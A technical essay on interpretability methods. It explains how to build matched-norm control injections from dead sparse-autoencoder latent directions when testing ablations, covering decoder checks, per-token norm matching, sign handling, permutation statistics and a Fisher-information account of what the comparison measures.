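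In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) look for latents that models use to answer questions about images. Removing their ten top spatial latents from PaliGemma 2, one at a time, lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by an average of 12.3 points. Doing the same with ten random latents from the same layers lowered it by 0.46 points, and for three of the ten, accuracy changed by exactly 0.00. Nearly half of the latents in their SAEs never activated on a set of visual questions, so a random draw could easily include inactive ones.

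The three accuracy changes of exactly 0.00 are not evidence here that the latents were silent. Batra and colleagues remove a latent by projecting its decoder direction out of the model's activations at the text tokens in every layer, which normally changes those activations even if the latent never fires. An accuracy change of 0.00 can mean that no answer changed, or that as many answers became right as became wrong. The audit would not justify excluding the three zeros, and doing so would raise the mean accuracy drop to only 0.66 points, far short of 12.3.

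The random removals therefore probably did something, but it is unclear how much. Batra and colleagues give each random latent an odds ratio of 1.0, meaning that it fires no more often on spatial questions than on others, but this ratio doesn't measure how often it fires on either. They also do not report the lengths of the projections. The spatial latents fire often on the test questions, so the activations may have much larger components along their directions than along the random ones, and removing them may have been a much larger edit. For this kind of ablation, the quantity to log is the length of the component removed at each token and layer.

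Drawing controls from latents that are known to fire reduces the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether editing latents can change the verb a model chooses after a singular or plural subject. For comparison, it uses three random sets of 50 active latents and averages the results. Hoang and colleagues and *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) go further and match their random latents for how often and how strongly they fire. A latent that is active somewhere in the data can still be inactive on a particular prompt, so the researcher also needs to log the edit norms.

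## Choosing the direction: what a dead latent's decoder holds

A dead latent never fires, but it still has a decoder direction. A matched-norm injection adds that direction to the activation, scaled to the same length as the edit under test. For the France latent, which fires at 15, the control is a vector of length 15 along the dead latent's $d_j$, so it does change the activation that later layers receive.

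The model may use a dead latent's decoder direction even though the SAE never does, because training can leave the latent pointing at something the model uses. If the latent never moved from a random starting point, the model makes little use of its direction. The latent's activations are all zero in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Dead latents that never moved

Training usually starts each decoder direction at a random vector and adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for one token is

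$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2 = -2\,z_j\,(h - \hat h) = -2\,z_j\,e$$

If $z_j$ is zero on every training token, this gradient is always zero and $d_j$ keeps its initial value. The latent's encoder weights get no gradient from the reconstruction either, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. If nothing else in the training moves the latent, its direction is still a random vector, and a newly sampled one would work equally well.

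Many latents can be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. They call a latent dead if it stays silent on 100,000 held-out examples, a looser test than silence on 10 million tokens. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The researchers trace the difference to a few components of the activation vector that have large, nearly constant values on every input.

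Write $\mu$ for the mean activation and $w_j$ for the encoder weights of latent $j$. The encoder's offsets are zero at the start, so the latent's value before the ReLU is

$$w_j \cdot h = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (h - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative enough, no input can raise the sum above zero, and the latent is "dead by ReLU". For example, suppose one component of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of $-0.01$ on the large component contributes about $-10$ on every input, and the latent never fires. If the first term is positive but other latents have much larger values, the latent never gets into the top $k$ and is "dead by TopK".

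How many latents die this way depends on $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 examples, Simon and colleagues derive

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15, which gives 39%. Their matching formula for TopK gives 98% when 64 of 8,192 latents can fire, and 98% is also what they observed before training. When they subtracted the mean activation first, the figure fell below 5%, which is good evidence that the mean was the cause.

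These latents are a slightly biased sample of random directions. The encoder weights of a latent that is dead by ReLU point away from the mean activation. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and in an SAE initialized this way, the latent's decoder direction points away from the mean too. With AlphaFold3's $\gamma$ and its 384 dimensions, the formula implies that this tilt is small, with an average cosine with the mean of about $-0.05$. An injection of length 15 would therefore move the activation by about 0.75 against the mean. However, the tilt has the same sign for all of these latents, so averaging over many of them doesn't remove it.

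### Dead latents that training has moved

A latent can also fire for a while and then die. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but they note that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents even when none were dead at the start. Each dead latent's decoder vector then keeps the direction it had reached.

That may be close to where it started. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) followed one SAE through training and found that most decoder directions had barely changed after 5% of the steps, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. A latent that died that early would probably still point close to its random starting direction. The paper also reports strong performance from SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8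 with their starting values. A latent can therefore contribute to the reconstruction while staying close to its random start, so this closeness doesn't show that a latent was never used.

Many training recipes also move latents after they die, in order to revive them. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that asks the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Li uses a version of it that, leaving out a scaling factor, is

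$$\Big\| \sum_{j \in D} a_j\, d_j - e \Big\|^2$$

where $D$ contains the 256 dead latents with the highest encoder values at that token and $a_j$ is the positive part of each value. Minimising this turns the dead directions towards the reconstruction error $e$. If a latent is still dead when training ends, it may point at something real in the activations that the SAE failed to capture. The error term affects the model's predictions, so injecting such a direction could add content that the model uses, even though no live latent stands for it.

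The auxiliary loss does not train every dead latent. It uses only the positive part of the encoder value, so a latent whose value is always negative gets no gradient from it, as Simon and colleagues note. One SAE can therefore contain some dead latents that the loss has pulled towards the error and others that it has never changed. To tell them apart, a researcher can run the encoder without the TopK step on a large sample of text and check whether each latent's value is ever positive. If it never is, the loss isn't training that latent now, though it may have earlier.

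A saved copy of the starting weights would show whether training changed the latent's decoder direction. Without one, the latent's encoder and decoder directions can be compared if the encoder started as a copy of the decoder. An untouched latent's two directions will still have a cosine of 1. Training would normally turn them by different amounts, so a cosine of 1 suggests that the latent is untouched.

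*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), part of Anthropic's early work on SAEs, used an older way to revive dead latents called resampling. Simon and colleagues describe it as periodically resetting dead latents towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. If a latent dies again after a reset, its direction comes from the data and is not random. Resampling can also leave the encoder and decoder aligned, so the cosine test is reliable only if the training code did not resample.

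Weight regularisation can remove the direction altogether. Jedryszek and Crook (2026, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*) penalised the squared size of the weights in a TopK SAE for a small language model. Only 1,699 of its 16,384 latents stayed alive, which they define as having a cosine above 0.1 between the encoder and decoder directions. Most of the others collapsed to zero norm.

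A squared penalty shortens a vector without changing its direction, so a researcher can recover the direction of even a very short decoder vector by rescaling it to length one, unless its length is exactly zero. But Jedryszek and Crook held the decoder vectors at length one in these experiments, so the penalty acted only on the encoder, and the decoder directions may well have survived. The researcher should therefore measure the decoder norm rather than rely on a report that a latent "collapsed".

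### Dead directions that copy live ones

The worst case for a control is a dead latent that points the same way as the latent under test. This happens, but rarely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE the paper examined closely, which has about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. The paper has no firm explanation, but suggests that two latents may have drifted so close together that training killed one to reduce the sparsity penalty.

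Suppose the France latent had a dead neighbour with a cosine of 0.97. An injection of length 15 along the neighbour's direction would add 14.6 units of the France latent's direction. The injection would therefore test the effect of amplifying the France latent, and a large effect would not be evidence of generic damage.

A negative cosine is equally a problem, because the injection would then remove the France latent's contribution, as the ablation does. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) shows that when a toy model squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions, some pairs of features point in opposite directions along one line. An SAE latent on that line can fire for one feature and stay at zero for the other. For five pairs, Bal found that ablating the latent when only the second feature was present had an effect of exactly zero, while steering along the same line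 changed that feature strongly and selectively.

These latents are silent rather than dead, since they fire for the other feature, and real models are far messier than an 8-dimensional toy model. But in the five pairs, ablating a latent has no effect even though its direction matters.

### How many independent directions there are

A single control direction could have an unusually large or small effect by chance, so a researcher needs several. The number of dead latents available depends mainly on how the SAE was trained. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B without an auxiliary loss, and 54% to 69% of latents were dead, depending on the layer. In its main runs, which kept the loss, at most 1% were dead. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, or roughly 800, and introduces a training method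 that brings the share close to zero.

At the low end, Li trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and found at most 3 dead latents per SAE at the recorded checkpoints. Three directions are too few to estimate how much the effect varies between directions. They are also poor candidates for random directions, because the auxiliary loss covers up to 256 dead latents at a time, so it includes all three and can train each one whenever its encoder value is positive.

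The SAEs with the most dead latents are thus often those trained without an auxiliary loss, and their dead directions may differ little from random vectors. SAEs trained with the loss usually have fewer dead latents, and these are more likely to carry structure. This weakens the case for requiring dead latents, since random vectors are available in any number if the aim is a direction without content. A dead direction shaped by training may resemble the vectors the model normally handles more closely, which could make it a better match for the ablation, but it is also more likely to have content.

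Having many dead latents doesn't help if their decoder directions are nearly the same. In a replication of Anthropic's early work, Neel Nanda found that latents that fire extremely rarely had almost identical encoder directions, even across SAEs trained from different random seeds. If their decoder directions were also identical, injecting a hundred of them would test only one direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the decoder directions of these latents were "indistinguishable from random", even though the latents shared an encoder direction. It suggests that the latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever they fired, training pushed their encoder weights down until the weights of all of them were concentrated on the same few weakly active neurons. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary. The latents were also very rare rather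 than strictly dead, and they came from SAEs trained on a different kind of activation, the neurons inside a block. An injection uses only the decoder, so the shared encoder direction is not by itself a reason to worry.

Decoder directions could still be similar in other SAEs, for instance if an auxiliary loss pulled many dead latents towards the same part of the error. For small edits, the effect of injecting $d_j$ is roughly proportional to $d_j \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output. If $g$ is equally likely to point anywhere, the correlation between the effects of two directions equals their cosine. The average over $m$ directions with a typical cosine of $c$ is then about as precise as an average over

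$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. Twenty directions with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair are worth only about 1.9.

### Checks before use

The checks below use only the SAE and model weights and a single scaling factor, so they need almost no compute.

The decoder norm should be clearly above zero. It is better to measure the norm on the weights as the training code saved them, because some software rescales every decoder vector to length one when it loads an SAE. This rescaling can make a vector of rounding noise look like a meaningful direction.

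The next step is to compute the absolute cosine between the dead latent's decoder direction and those of the latent under test and the other live latents. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, and the largest of 16,384 such cosines would be about 0.09. A cosine of 0.4 with a live latent is therefore not plausibly due to chance, and training has probably moved the dead latent. This matters most if the live latent fires on the test prompts or responds to something related to the answer. If the dead latent overlaps modestly with the latent under test, the researcher can subtract the overlapping part and rescale the rest. It is better to discard a near-copy.

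The chosen dead latents also need comparing with each other, because an average absolute cosine well above the value for random directions means that the set contains fewer independent directions than latents. Jedryszek and Crook give the random value as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 0.035 for their 512-dimensional model and 0.017 for 2,304 dimensions. The latents of one unregularised SAE for their model averaged 0.043.

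The last check is the direct effect on the output logits. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so an injected vector is still part of the sum at the end, where the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. Some directions therefore raise or lower the answer's logit even if no later layer responds to them. For the France example, this direct effect is approximately

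$$\frac{15}{s}\,(u_{\text{France}} - \bar u) \cdot d_j$$

where $u_{\text{France}}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for "France", $\bar u$ is the average row, and $s$ is the factor by which the model's final normalisation divides the stream. Subtracting the average row makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researcher can compute the same quantity for a thousand random directions and see whether the dead latent's value is unusual.

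The table shows five invented candidates for the France experiment, in a model with 2,304 dimensions. The last column of numbers gives each candidate's direct effect on the logit of "France", in standard deviations of the effect for random directions.

| Candidate | Decoder norm | Cosine with France latent | Largest cosine with another live latent | Direct effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
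| A | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.4 | Keep |
| B | 0.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined | Discard: no direction |
| C | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 5.1 | Discard: copies the France latent |
| D | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.41 | −0.8 | Treat as trained, not random |
| E | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.2 | Keep |

Candidate E is still usable as a control, even though its direct effect is fairly large. About 1 in 36 random directions would have an effect at least that large, positive or negative, and the control is supposed to measure how much an arbitrary edit of norm 15 can do. Dropping every direction that affects the answer would shrink the control effect and make the France latent look more specific than it is. A direct effect of 5 or 6 standard deviations would be a reason to drop a latent, because a random direction would almost never have one that large, so the latent probably carries content related to the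 answer.

Researchers should fix the cut-offs before running any injections, for the same reason that it is wrong to discard control ablations based on their effects. Reporting how many candidates failed each check and what their injections did also helps readers see whether the exclusions changed the result.

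## Injecting the direction at matched norm

After choosing a dead latent, the researcher adds a single vector at every token where the live latent fires. Unlike ablating the live latent, this control leaves that latent's contribution in place.

Write $z_t$ for the live latent's activation at token $t$, $d$ for its decoder vector and $d_k$ for the decoder vector of the $k$-th dead latent. The two interventions are

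$$\text{ablation:}\quad h_t' = h_t - z_t\, d$$

$$\text{injection:}\quad h_t' = h_t \pm z_t\,\|d\|\,\frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|}$$

Both edits have length $z_t\|d\|$, and both are zero wherever the live latent is silent.

Three searches of arXiv found no study that names dead-latent injection as its control, though they would have missed blog posts and forum threads. The closest published control is from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, they tested whether steering against an SAE latent stops a model from reproducing memorised personal details such as names and phone numbers. They subtract twice the latent's contribution, so their edit is twice as long as an ablation's. Their control edits the same tokens by the same lengths, but replaces the direction with either a random vector or the decoder direction of another latent drawn from the same SAE. They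 exclude dead latents from the draw, whereas the procedure below uses only dead ones.

### The steps

1. Run the model on the prompt without an edit and record $z_t$ at every token.
2. Multiply each $z_t$ by the length of the live latent's decoder vector to get the edit norm at that token.
3. Rescale the dead latent's decoder vector to length one, multiply it by each edit norm and add the result to the activation at the same token. Run the later layers and score the output with the metric used for the ablation.
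4. Repeat step 3 with the sign reversed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other dead directions.

The control needs only one unedited run per prompt, because an edit to the residual stream at one layer can reach other tokens only through later blocks and so doesn't change the activations recorded at that layer. Each edited run can also start from the edited layer, which saves computation. With 100 prompts, 50 directions and two signs, the control takes 10,000 of these partial runs.

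For the positive sign, adding the vector to $h$ directly gives the same result as setting the dead latent's activation to 15, decoding, and adding the reconstruction error back. The SAE could never produce an activation of $-15$, so it is simpler to add the vector directly for both signs.

To test the code, the researcher can inject the live latent's own direction, with a negative sign, in place of the dead latent's. The result should match ablating the live latent, apart from rounding.

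The injection copies its lengths from the live latent, so it is vacuous whenever that latent is inactive. This happened in 2 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal information that Lee and colleagues tested. The selected latent was essentially inactive, so neither edit had an effect, and they labelled these cases "inactive" instead of computing a ratio of two zeros.

### Matching each token separately

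The injection should match the ablation's length at each token, rather than use the live latent's average length at every token. Suppose a latent fires at 15, 5 and 1 on three tokens of a ten-token prompt. Its average over those three is 7, so the injection would be less than half as long as the ablation where the latent fires at 15, and seven times as long where it fires at 1. Averaging over all ten tokens gives 2.1, and the injection would then also change seven tokens that the ablation leaves unchanged.

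Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that an average activation norm can be misleading. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with vectors of length 1,000, which they chose with the average activation norm of 1,577 in mind. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to an activation of that norm should make the activation 1.18 times as long, but they measured 1.57. They attribute the gap to generated tokens, whose activations have an average norm of only about 840. At that norm, the expected factor is about 1.56.

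Another option is to make the edit a fixed share of each token's activation norm, as *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) does when it steers a reasoning model. This keeps the relative disturbance constant, which is useful for comparing steering vectors. But an ablation's edit varies with the latent's activation from token to token, so a fixed share doesn't match it.

The injected direction should be the same at every token, since the live latent's is. A dead latent's direction is already fixed, but a researcher who uses random vectors has to draw one vector per run and use it throughout, as Lee and colleagues do. Later attention layers combine information from many tokens. Nine edits of length 5 in the same direction add up to a vector of length 45, while nine in unrelated directions typically add up to one of length 15. Drawing a new vector at each token could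 therefore make the control too weak even if the length of every edit matched.

If the ablation zeroes a set of latents, the injected vector should match the length of their summed contribution at each token. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches control ablations on the same length, adding latents to the control set in random order until the length of their summed contribution is within a tolerance of the target. An injection doesn't require this search because the researcher can set its length exactly.

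Token-by-token matching works best on fixed text. If the model writes its own continuation, the ablated and injected runs soon contain different words, and the recorded activations no longer apply. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) shows how far matching can drift. It matched a group of SAE latents with a random control group for activity on the fitting data, but during generation the SAE group was active on 3.53% of states and the control group on 26.35%. Scoring the probability of a fixed answer avoids this drift. If the experiment needs free generation, the researcher can recompute the live latent's activation at each new token of the control run, but should then report the edit norms of both runs because they may differ.

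### Decoder lengths and units

Many SAEs keep every decoder vector at length one, so both decoder lengths drop out of the formula. Jedryszek and Crook list this constraint among the defaults of SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. In other SAEs, the lengths matter. Suppose the France latent's decoder vector has length 0.5 and its recorded activation is 30, so the ablation still makes an edit of norm 15. If the dead latent's decoder vector has length 0.2, adding 30 times that vector makes an edit of norm 6. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) divides each decoder vector by its length before steering, so that the strength of the intervention doesn't depend on the vector's original length.

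Software that rescales decoder vectors on loading, and adjusts the activations to compensate, can cause a related mistake. A researcher who saved the activation of 30 before the rescaling and multiplies it by the new decoder length of 1 will inject a vector of length 30, twice as long as intended.

The SAE may also work on a rescaled copy of the model's activations. If the code multiplies $h$ by 0.48 before encoding, a contribution of length 15 in the model's units has length 7.2 in the SAE's, and the researcher has to divide a vector in the SAE's units by 0.48 before adding it to the model. The most reliable way to avoid all these errors is to measure the ablation's edit inside the model, by subtracting the activation before the edit from the activation after it in 32-bit arithmetic. The injected vector should have the same length as this difference.

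### Special tokens

Prompts often begin with a start-of-text marker, whose activation can be very different from those of ordinary tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that SAE reconstructions at the first position had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the original activation, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including that position lowered the explained variance of one public SAE from 0.863 to $-3.5$, so the reconstruction was much worse than predicting the mean.

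An activation that the SAE reconstructs so poorly is a bad guide to how strong a control should be. If a latent fired at 400 on the start marker and at 15 on the final token, the injection would mostly test the effect of disturbing the marker. It is better to leave the marker out of both the ablation and the injection. Chat models have other markers, such as those that open and close each turn. There may be good reasons to edit these, but the researcher has to treat them the same way in both conditions.

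### Edit norm or activation norm

Two edits of the same length can leave activations of different lengths. For an ablation with a unit decoder direction,

$$\|h - z d\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot h) + z^2$$

In the France example, $\|h\| = 100$ and $z = 15$. Assume that $d \cdot h$ is also 15 and that the dead direction is orthogonal to both $h$ and $d$. The ablation then changes the squared norm from 10,000 to $10{,}000 - 450 + 225 = 9{,}775$, while injecting the dead direction with either sign changes it to $10{,}000 + 225 = 10{,}225$.

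| Intervention | Edit norm | Activation norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Ablation, $h - 15\,d$ | 15 | 98.9 |
| Injection, $h \pm 15\,d_k$ | 15 | 101.1 |
| Substitution, $h - 15\,d + 15\,d_k$ | 21.2 | 100 |

The ablation shortens the activation and the injection lengthens it, leaving a gap of about 2% between the two norms. Later blocks normalise the stream before they read it, so a gap this small probably matters little. The two edits also turn the activation by almost the same angle, 8.6 degrees for the ablation and 8.5 for the injection. The gap in norm grows with the size of the edit. If $z$ and $d \cdot h$ were both 45, the ablation would leave a norm of 89.3 and the injection one of 109.7.

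The edit norm is the quantity to match, with the resulting norm reported beside it, because matching the resulting norm isn't possible here. Adding a vector orthogonal to $h$ always increases its norm, so no amount of the dead direction can bring the norm down to 98.9. That would take a direction whose inner product with $h$ is at least 15 in absolute value, and the typical value for a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is 2.1.

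Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen check the change in norm and the cosine between the activations before and after the edit. Both checks make sense in their experiments because the edits are about as long as the activations themselves. Steering lengthened the activation by a factor of 1.57 with one latent, 1.50 with three latents together and 1.58 with random directions, and the cosine was 0.64 in every case.

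A third condition, substitution, removes the live latent's contribution and adds the dead direction in its place, returning the norm to exactly 100. If the probability of "France" fell only because the ablation shortened the activation, it should recover under substitution. If it stays near 0.30, the lost length was not the cause. A further fall is harder to interpret because the edit now has norm 21.2 and combines a removal with an addition, so substitution is better used alongside the injection than in place of it.

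Multiplying the ablated activation by 100/98.9 also restores the norm. This is a gentler way to test the effect of the lost length, since it barely changes the size of the total edit, from 15 to 15.04.

Assuming that $d \cdot h$ equals $z$ simplifies the arithmetic, but the two can differ in real SAEs because the encoder computes $z$ with its own weights and the contributions of other live latents can overlap with $d$. If $d \cdot h$ were 7.5, the ablation would leave the norm at exactly 100. Researchers should therefore compute the resulting norm for each prompt.

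### Why not divide by the edit norm afterwards

Noël provides the best evidence that the comparison must account for edit size, whether by matching norms or by injecting at a convenient length and dividing every effect by its edit norm. He sorted latents by how often they fire and found that the median edit norm of an ablation was 3.60 in the rarest tenth and 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. An injection of length 15 would suit a typical latent in the second group but would be about four times too long for one in the first. Matching therefore requires injecting at each tested latent's own norm.

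He then compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained SAE with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. He measured each effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the edit moves the model's next-token probabilities. The typical ratio of trained to untrained effects was 0.683, so the trained latents seemed to matter less. After he divided each effect by its edit norm, the ratio for the same latents was 1.687, so the trained ones seemed to matter more. The groups were small (40 latents against 35), and the 95% interval for the first ratio ran up to 0.961, just below the value of 1 that would mean no difference. Still, dividing by the norm changed the ratio by a large factor, 2.5, which suggests that the untrained SAE's edits were typically about two and a half times as long as the trained SAE's.

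Dividing by the norm assumes that the effect is proportional to the length of the edit. That is roughly true of small changes in a log-probability. But KL divergence is zero without an edit and can't be negative, so for small edits it grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length quadruples the KL divergence, and dividing by the norm still leaves a factor of two. If Noël's edits were this small, dividing by the squared norm would have raised the ratio to about 4. A matched injection doesn't need an assumption about proportionality because the edits have equal length.

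### Who chooses the token

A latent usually fires at many tokens, and researchers who measure its effect at only one often pick the token where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that this makes the choice of token depend on the SAE. He matched latents across two public SAEs for the same model by how similar their decoder directions were. Even among pairs with a cosine above 0.9, the strongest activation was at the same token for only 60.2% of latents in one sample and 52.3% in another.

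To see how much this matters, he trained six SAEs from the same starting weights for each of two Gemma models, so that he could compare each latent across all six. When he chose tokens separately for each SAE, apparent disagreement between SAEs about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects on one model and 11.9% on the other. When he measured all six at shared tokens, the figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. The size of the drop on the second model depends partly on how the shared tokens are chosen, since a different rule gave 6.3% instead of 2.4%.

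A dead latent has no token where it fires most strongly, so the injection has to use the live latent's position. The ablation and its control then share the same tokens, so position cannot explain a difference between them. The size of that difference may still depend on the chosen token, since the model may use the live latent's content at one token but not at another. Testing several tokens where the live latent fires, chosen before looking at any effects, shows how much the difference varies. Latents from two SAEs need to be compared at the same list of tokens.

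### Both signs

Ablation has a natural sign, because it removes something. A dead latent's direction has none. Write $v$ for the injected vector, $f$ for the log-probability of the answer, $g$ for its gradient and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives. For small edits,

$$f(h \pm v) \approx f(h) \pm g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

The middle term reverses with the sign, so if one sign raises the answer's log-probability, the other tends to lower it. The last term is the disturbance common to both signs. Suppose one sign changes the log-probability by $+0.04$ and the other by $-0.08$. The part that reverses is 0.06 in size and the shared part is $-0.02$. A researcher who tested only the first sign would conclude that the injection does no harm.

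With larger edits, adding and subtracting a direction can have different kinds of effects. Bal found that steering a toy model with the wrong sign had an effect of exactly 0.0, because it pushed the output into a range that the model's final ReLU clips to zero. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers language models with both signs because the two signs of one latent can promote effects that seem unrelated. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three latents together and report that they couldn't reliably predict which sign would cause the characteristic damage to unrelated tasks. Subtracting the directions from Qwen's activations caused it, but on Gemma the clearest case came from adding them.

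The two signs of a direction should count as one direction in any test because they are not independent draws. A cautious rule is to take the more damaging sign for each direction, which makes the control harder to beat and prevents the researcher from choosing the convenient sign.

### How many directions

Suppose the researcher has run $K$ directions, and $b$ of them lowered the probability of "France" at least as much as the ablation did. If the live latent's direction were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $K + 1$. The permutation p-value is therefore

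$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}$$

Even when all $K$ control directions have smaller effects than the ablation, $p$ can't fall below $1/(K+1)$. For that case, the third column of the table gives a 95% upper bound on the share of all such directions that would have at least as large an effect as the ablation.

| Directions tested | Smallest possible p-value | Upper bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
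| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 0.010 | 3.0% |

Five directions are too few for a claim about one latent, because nearly half of all directions could be as damaging as the ablation and the sample could still miss them all. Five can be enough for a claim about a large class of latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses five controls per latent but pools them over the whole class. Hoang and colleagues run 20 control ablations for each comparison.

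Lee and colleagues also tested 20 decoder directions in each of four cases where the model had to reproduce a name. In these cases, 0, 2, 14 and 20 of the directions suppressed the name more strongly than the selected latent, giving p-values of 0.048, 0.14, 0.71 and 1. In the first case, the selected latent lowered the average log-probability by 1.06, while the controls lowered it by an average of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The p-value of 0.048 greatly understates this gap because it depends only on the ranking. In the last case, the controls averaged a drop of 9.10 with a standard deviation of 6.38, so an average over just a few directions could have been far higher or lower. Plotting the effect of every direction beside that of the ablation shows both the size of the gap and the spread among the controls.

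Using more prompts does not make up for testing too few directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main random control on Qwen has 2,400 completions, but they come from 50 directions, so the sample size for a claim about directions is 50. Their control on Gemma used five directions, and two of them produced all of its degenerate outputs on unrelated tasks.

Testing many latents raises the number of directions needed again. A researcher who tests 36 latents and wants to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% needs a p-value of about 0.0014 for each latent, which requires at least 719 directions. If the SAE has fewer dead latents than that, random unit vectors can make up the difference, as long as the researcher reports the two kinds of direction separately.

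## What an injected direction controls for, and what it leaves open

The injections test whether any disturbance of this size at these tokens would lower the probability of "France" as much as the ablation does. If the injections lower it much less, the direction of the ablation's edit must matter.

A direction can affect the model's output for reasons that have little to do with the latent's content. The output may be sensitive to any change along that direction, including changes that other latents make. For small edits, a formula gives the output's response to different directions, which clarifies what the comparison measures.

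### What the comparison measures

Take the KL divergence as the outcome. Write $p_a$ for the original probability of token $a$ and $\Delta_a$ for the change that the edit makes to its logit. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the new log-probability is $\log p_a + \Delta_a$ minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Averaging the difference between the old and new log-probabilities gives

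$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \sum_a p_a e^{\Delta_a} - \sum_a p_a \Delta_a$$

This is exact. When the changes are small, the first term is close to the mean of the $\Delta_a$ plus half their variance, and the mean cancels against the second term:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

The variance weights each token by its original probability. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.80 and an edit lowers its logit by 0.1 without changing any others, the variance is $0.1^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.0016$. The formula gives a KL of 0.00080, and the exact value is 0.00082.

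Now let $v$ be the edit and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the edited activation. For a small edit, $\Delta \approx Jv$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} F v, \qquad F = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big) J$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the model's output, pulled back to the edited layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves an equivalent result and uses it to choose steering vectors that disturb unrelated predictions as little as possible. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that $F$ contains the exact second derivatives of the KL at zero edit, although computing it requires only first derivatives of the network. The network's second derivatives appear only in a term multiplied by the gradient of the KL, which is zero when there is no edit. If the edit covers several tokens, $v$ lists the edits at all of them, and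 $F$ has rows and columns for each.

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. For a unit vector $u$ of this kind in $n$ dimensions, each squared component averages $1/n$ and the product of two different components averages zero. The average of $u^{\top} F u$ is therefore $\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. Dividing the ablation's KL by the average KL of isotropic injections with the same norm gives

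$$R = \frac{d^{\top} F d}{\mathrm{tr}(F)/n}$$

The norm cancels in $R$, which compares the output's sensitivity along $d$ with its sensitivity along an average direction. The formula includes no other information about the latent, such as which text it fires on.

Suppose the activation has only four dimensions and $F = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1, 1, 1)$. The trace is 12, so the control average is 3.

| Direction | $d^{\top} F d$ | Relative to the control average |
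|---|---|---|
| France latent, on the first axis | 9 | 3.0 |
| Any other latent on the first axis | 9 | 3.0 |
| A latent with cosine 0.8 to the first axis | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| A latent on the second axis | 1 | 0.33 |

The France latent scores three times as high as the control, which shows that it lies along a sensitive direction in this prompt, but not that the direction represents France. A latent for cooking or contract law would score the same if its direction lay on the same axis, and even a latent 37 degrees from that axis would score twice the average. A latent can also score below the control and still affect the output. The latent on the second axis does, though by less than an average direction of the same length.

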